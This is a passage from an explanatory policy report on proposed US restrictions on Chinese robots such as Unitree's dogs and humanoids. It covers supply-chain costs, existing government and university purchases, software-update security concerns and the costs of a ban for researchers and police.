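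Four-legged robots are a different market, with well-established American suppliers. Boston Dynamics makes the robot dog Spot, and IEEE Spectrum's *Proposed Chinese Robot Ban Is Latest U.S. Tech Sovereignty Move* (2026) names Ghost Robotics as one of the few companies able to meet demand from US government buyers. Unitree sold 33,294 four-legged robots and only 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026).

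Price is the obstacle to buying alternatives to Chinese robots. The police in Topeka, Kansas, paid $5,360 for their first Unitree dog in 2025, while the Los Angeles police acquired a Boston Dynamics dog for $277,918 in 2023, according to The Wire China's *While Politicians Fret, Unitree Is Selling Robots Across America*. A Topeka police spokesman said that companies such as Boston Dynamics had a much better product but that his department could not afford it. The 52-fold difference is still far larger than the gap for surveillance cameras, where a basic Hikvision model cost a little under half as much as its foreign competitors.

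### Parts and the cost of avoiding Chinese suppliers

Actuators, the units that move a humanoid's joints, each combine a motor with gears, bearings and control electronics. The consulting firm McKinsey's article *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, which uses funding data up to 2025, puts actuators at 40 to 60 per cent of the cost of a humanoid's parts. It also describes who supplies each kind of part.

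| Part | Share of parts cost | Suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | Within actuators | Many, because electric cars and factories use similar motors | Strong, through its electric car industry |
| Precision gears | Within actuators | Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco (Japan), Leaderdrive (China) | A newer competitor |
| Bearings and encoders, which measure a joint's position | Within actuators | Large base for standard bearings | 40 per cent of production |
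| Magnets | Within actuators | Mostly Chinese | About 90 per cent of processing and refining |
| Batteries | 5 to 10 per cent | CATL (China), LG Energy Solution and Samsung SDI (South Korea), Panasonic (Japan) | One of several large producers |
| Lidar, cameras and other sensors | 10 to 20 per cent | Many for lidar and cameras, few for force sensors | One of several producers of lidar |
| Computing modules | 10 to 15 per cent | Mostly Nvidia (United States) for AI | Chinese robot makers also need foreign chips |

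The 40 per cent figure comes second-hand from Robohorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026), which summarises a McKinsey report. The last entry draws on a Foundation for Defense of Democracies brief, *As Chinese Robotics Industry Surges, Senate Considers Limited Federal Procurement Ban* (2026), which describes Chinese companies as struggling to find advanced chips at home because of US export controls.

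China's lead is clearest in magnets. It also mines about 69 per cent of the world's rare earths, the metals that make these magnets strong enough for a robot's joints. China has recently changed its export licensing for them, and Elon Musk has said that magnet shortages affected production of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus. Even a motor from Japan or Germany may contain a Chinese magnet. The Buy American test would not reveal this, because it covers only the parts that go directly into the robot.

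The most widely repeated estimate of the cost of avoiding Chinese suppliers is for the Gen 2 version of Optimus. Robohorizon reports that the robot's parts would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them, and credits an analysis that McKinsey cited. *Humanoid Buy #2*, an investment newsletter (Trader Joe, 2026), gives nearly the same numbers and credits Morgan Stanley research from 2025. Both are almost certainly repeating the same estimate, so their agreement doesn't confirm it.

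The estimate compares two parts lists for one design at a time when few companies make such parts in quantity. McKinsey expects costs to fall as production grows, and a redesigned robot might need fewer of the parts that China supplies cheaply. The ratio between the two prices, nearly three to one, is therefore a better guide than either price alone. Reyk Knuhtsen, an analyst at the consultancy SemiAnalysis, similarly told The Wire China that components cost several times more in the United States than around Shenzhen.

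Judging by Unitree's accounts, the Chinese cost can be much lower than $46,000. Its humanoids sold for an average of $25,000 in 2025, down from $85,000 in 2023, and the company's profit margin was nearly 60 per cent, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. If the margin on humanoids was about the same, each cost roughly $10,000 to make. Some of these robots are smaller and simpler than Optimus. Unitree also makes most of its components itself, including motors and gearboxes, and buys only items such as battery cells, memory and the main computing board, according to ChinaTalk's *Unitree Goes Public* (2026).

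Until the end of 2028, the FCC lets a domestic robot have up to 35 per cent foreign parts by cost, so an American company can still use some Chinese parts. But a company that bought all its actuators, which move the joints, from abroad would fail the test even if every other part were American, because actuators make up at least 40 per cent of the cost, according to McKinsey's breakdown.

American robot makers would therefore gain from a ban on finished Chinese robots only if they could still buy Chinese parts, as IEEE Spectrum points out. Japan and South Korea make many of the important components and might replace some Chinese suppliers, but they could not quickly replace China's magnets. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, warned in Demaitre (2026), *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports*, that China could use its control of magnets to retaliate.

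### Chinese robots already in the United States

There appears to be no official count of Chinese robots in the United States, but Unitree's sales give a rough idea. The United States accounted for 13.3 per cent of its revenue in the latest period covered by its prospectus, down from 19.5 per cent in the previous period, according to *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If those periods are 2025 and 2024, American buyers spent about 226 million yuan, or roughly $32 million, on Unitree products in 2025, three times as much as the year before, even though the US share fell.

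Unitree sold 38,926 robots worldwide from 2023 to 2025. If Americans bought 13 to 20 per cent of them, matching their share of the company's revenue, they bought between 5,000 and 8,000. The true number could fall outside that range because buyers in different countries choose models at very different prices. One distributor, RoboStore, has sold more than 1,500 robots, according to Ars Technica's *US distributor of China's most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026). Neither figure includes robot vacuums, which are far more common and which the FCC listing also covers.

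For particular kinds of user, the evidence is mostly single purchases.

| User | What is known |
|---|---|
| Army | Agreed to buy four Unitree dogs since 2023, for more than $60,000 |
| Energy Department laboratory | Asked for quotes on one Unitree humanoid in May 2026 |
| Agriculture Department laboratory | Asked for quotes on a dog equal to Unitree's Go1, to map plants |
| Police | Forces in Kansas, Washington state and Florida have bought Unitree dogs; Topeka has three |
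| Universities | More than 150 have been customers of RoboStore |
| Federal contractors | No count; technology companies such as Amazon and Nvidia have bought Unitree robots |

The Army figure comes from spending records that The Wire China examined. Three waivers from the Buy American rules also add up to four robot dogs: *Two (2) Unitree Robotics Go1 EDU Quadrupedal Robots* (2023), *One (1) Unitree Robotics Go2 EDU* (2024) and *Unitree Go2 EDU with accessories* (2024). The stated reason for all three was that American companies did not offer enough suitable robots. The first took five days to approve. In the last, the Army Research Laboratory wrote that the Go2 was the only robot it had found that met its needs for voice recognition and movement, which included a front flip and "many kinds of creative dances".

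The Energy Department request shows how little Section 889 affects these purchases. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Unitree G1 EDU Ultimate U4 \*No Substitutes\** (2026) asked sellers to certify in writing that they complied with Section 889 and, as its title indicates, ruled out any other robot. The two requirements do not conflict because Section 889 does not name Unitree. Chan reported that the Pentagon has since added Unitree to a separate list of companies it links to the Chinese military. The listing bars Unitree from Defense Department contracts but does not stop other buyers.

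The Agriculture Department's request was less strict because it allowed an equivalent machine. Neither request proves that the laboratory bought a machine. The Senate's robot bill would affect the Energy and Agriculture departments more than the Army, because its exemption for robot research covers four departments but not those two.

American robots have a larger presence in police and security work than these records might suggest. More than 60 bomb squads and tactical police teams in the United States and Canada were using Spot by November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025), which relied on Boston Dynamics' own data. Testifying to Congress in June 2026 for an American maker of mobile robots, Fiorillo (2026) said that the Department of Homeland Security, federal police and the military used the company's machines against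 improvised explosives. Chinese humanoids in the United States are used almost entirely for research and entertainment, according to Semafor's *FCC ban on new Chinese robots also hits US firms*.

Robots are easier to remove when there are few of them and their work can be done another way. A rural carrier that removed Huawei equipment had to keep its customers connected while it rebuilt the network. A police force that retires a robot dog loses a useful tool but can go back to sending officers. Agencies could also find their robots by phoning a few laboratories, which would not have worked for cameras spread over hundreds of military sites.

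### What robotics researchers would lose

Researchers have the strongest reason to object to purchase bans, because much of their work needs robots cheap enough to risk breaking. Research and education provide 73.6 per cent of Unitree's humanoid revenue, according to eWeek. Alex Robey, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who studies AI in robots, told The Wire China that "there just aren't American options that an academic lab could reasonably afford". A Texas distributor told the same publication that most of its Unitree customers buy for research.

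ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that cutting off Chinese hardware would make it harder for American researchers to keep their lead in robot software. Researchers need robots to test their software on, and the robots fall and wear out, so laboratories value low prices and steady supply.

Switching to another make of robot involves more than buying a new machine, because a laboratory's programs, training data and earlier results may all depend on one model. In *Chinese legged/humanoids banned in USA, what are the alternatives?*, a user of a forum for the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of free robotics software, noted that Unitree's Go2 and its G1 humanoid both work with that software, and asked whether the ban would encourage designs that anyone can copy and build.

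These accounts come from people who use or sell the robots and so have an interest in keeping them. But the prices support their accounts, and so do the Army's waivers, since the Army had no obvious reason to favour a Chinese supplier. The shortage has more to do with manufacturing than with science. Martina reported for Reuters in August 2026 that Unitree had based its most successful robot dogs on research that the US military paid for, according to a former defence official and three of the researchers.

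RoboStore may offer an American replacement. It plans to build its own robots on Long Island, including one for universities, and expects to open the factory fully by early 2027, according to Humanoid.guide's *RoboStore plans US humanoid robot production for 2027*. RoboStore has not shown that it can match Unitree's prices. Evan Beard wrote on LinkedIn that his company, Standard Bots, strongly supported the ban and had argued for such a measure in Washington, according to Demaitre. Standard Bots makes robot arms in New York but doesn't sell the cheap walking robots that laboratories would have to replace.

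### Why a robot can change after purchase

Section 889's restrictions on a camera depend on who made it or the parts inside it, which does not change after the camera leaves the factory. Software updates to cameras and routers rarely change what the devices are for. But a robot's software determines how it moves and what it does, and that software can change in several ways after an agency buys the robot.

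The maker can send an update that changes how the robot walks, what it records or where it sends the recordings. The owner or the maker can also replace the AI model that turns camera images and instructions into movement, so a robot that could only patrol a corridor one year might open doors the next. Some of a robot's functions may run on the maker's servers, where the maker can change them without touching the robot. Unitree expects this part of its business to grow, and in its prospectus, Unitree (2026) planned to spend about $279 million on AI models for robots, nearly half of the money for its four main projects.

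The security findings behind the FCC listing mostly concern software and network connections. K&L Gates describes the break-ins and a possible back door. The Wire China says a team of American and European researchers also reported in September 2025 that a Unitree humanoid sent sound and images to servers in China. One of the researchers said Unitree had turned down his offer to help fix the problems. Unitree replied that it would repair any flaw that customers clearly reported, and that it did not collect private data without the user's permission.

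A list of the robot's parts and their makers would not have revealed any of these problems. The maker's nationality still matters, because the Chinese government can compel companies in China to cooperate, and a maker that controls updates has lasting access to the machine. This argument is stronger for a robot than for a camera, but it concerns whoever controls the software, which may not be the company that built the robot's body.

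Chan reported that Nvidia announced a humanoid design in June 2026 that uses a Unitree body. A laboratory may also buy a Chinese robot, run its own programs on it and keep it off the internet. Conversely, a Chinese AI model could run an American-built robot. To judge the risk, a buyer would need to know who can send updates, where the data goes and whether the owner can block the updates and the data transfers, and would need to check again after a major update.

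The FCC's waiver lets Chinese makers, too, keep sending software updates. Steptoe notes that the permitted updates include fixes for security flaws, so the agency accepted some risk from the makers to reduce the risk from attackers who could exploit those flaws.

### Cheap to remove, expensive to replace

Supporters of an early ban argue that it costs little because few Chinese robots are in use, while critics argue that it costs a lot because there are few alternatives. The available numbers support both arguments, which are about separate costs.

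If Americans own 8,000 Unitree robots, the top of the rough range above, replacing each with a $100,000 machine would cost $800 million. The FCC accepted costs of $4.98 billion for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment in rural networks. The $800 million is far too high as a forecast, since most of the Unitree robots are cheap robot dogs whose owners would not spend $100,000 on a replacement. Replacing the Army's four robot dogs at $100,000 each would cost $400,000.

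A laboratory with $50,000 could buy nine robot dogs at the price Topeka paid, but not one Boston Dynamics machine at $100,000. The Huawei ban often redirected money to Nokia or Ericsson, but a ban on buying these dogs would not redirect the laboratory's money to an American supplier. The laboratory would buy nothing or use an older robot for longer. Some research would not be done, and a budget for replacing equipment would not include that loss.

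The cost of a ban therefore depends heavily on the buyer. A federal police unit already has American alternatives and can usually pay for them. A university laboratory has few affordable options, and a ban on spending federal grants would affect it almost at once. The FCC listing would take longer to affect laboratories because, according to Ma, the FCC has authorized Unitree's G1, H2 and R1 humanoids and its Go2, B2 and A2 dogs. Laboratories can keep buying these models until Unitree stops making them or the FCC withdraws its authorization.

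IDC forecasts shipments of more than 750,000 humanoids in 2030, about 15 times the 2026 rate. If Chinese companies kept their share and the United States stayed open to them, removing their robots later would cost much more. Alternatives might become cheaper by then, but a ban does not guarantee that. Stieler told Demaitre that the United States still has no competitive mass-market maker of consumer drones despite years of restrictions on DJI, and that the American company Skydio left the consumer market in 2023.

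Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution criticized the drone ban in IEEE Spectrum, saying that the government had switched suddenly when it could have built up domestic production and reduced its dependence on China gradually. A robot ban could be more gradual if it first stopped new purchases for police and security work, where American machines exist, and set a later date for research. That would limit the number of Chinese robots where a security failure would matter most, while laboratories waited for an affordable alternative.
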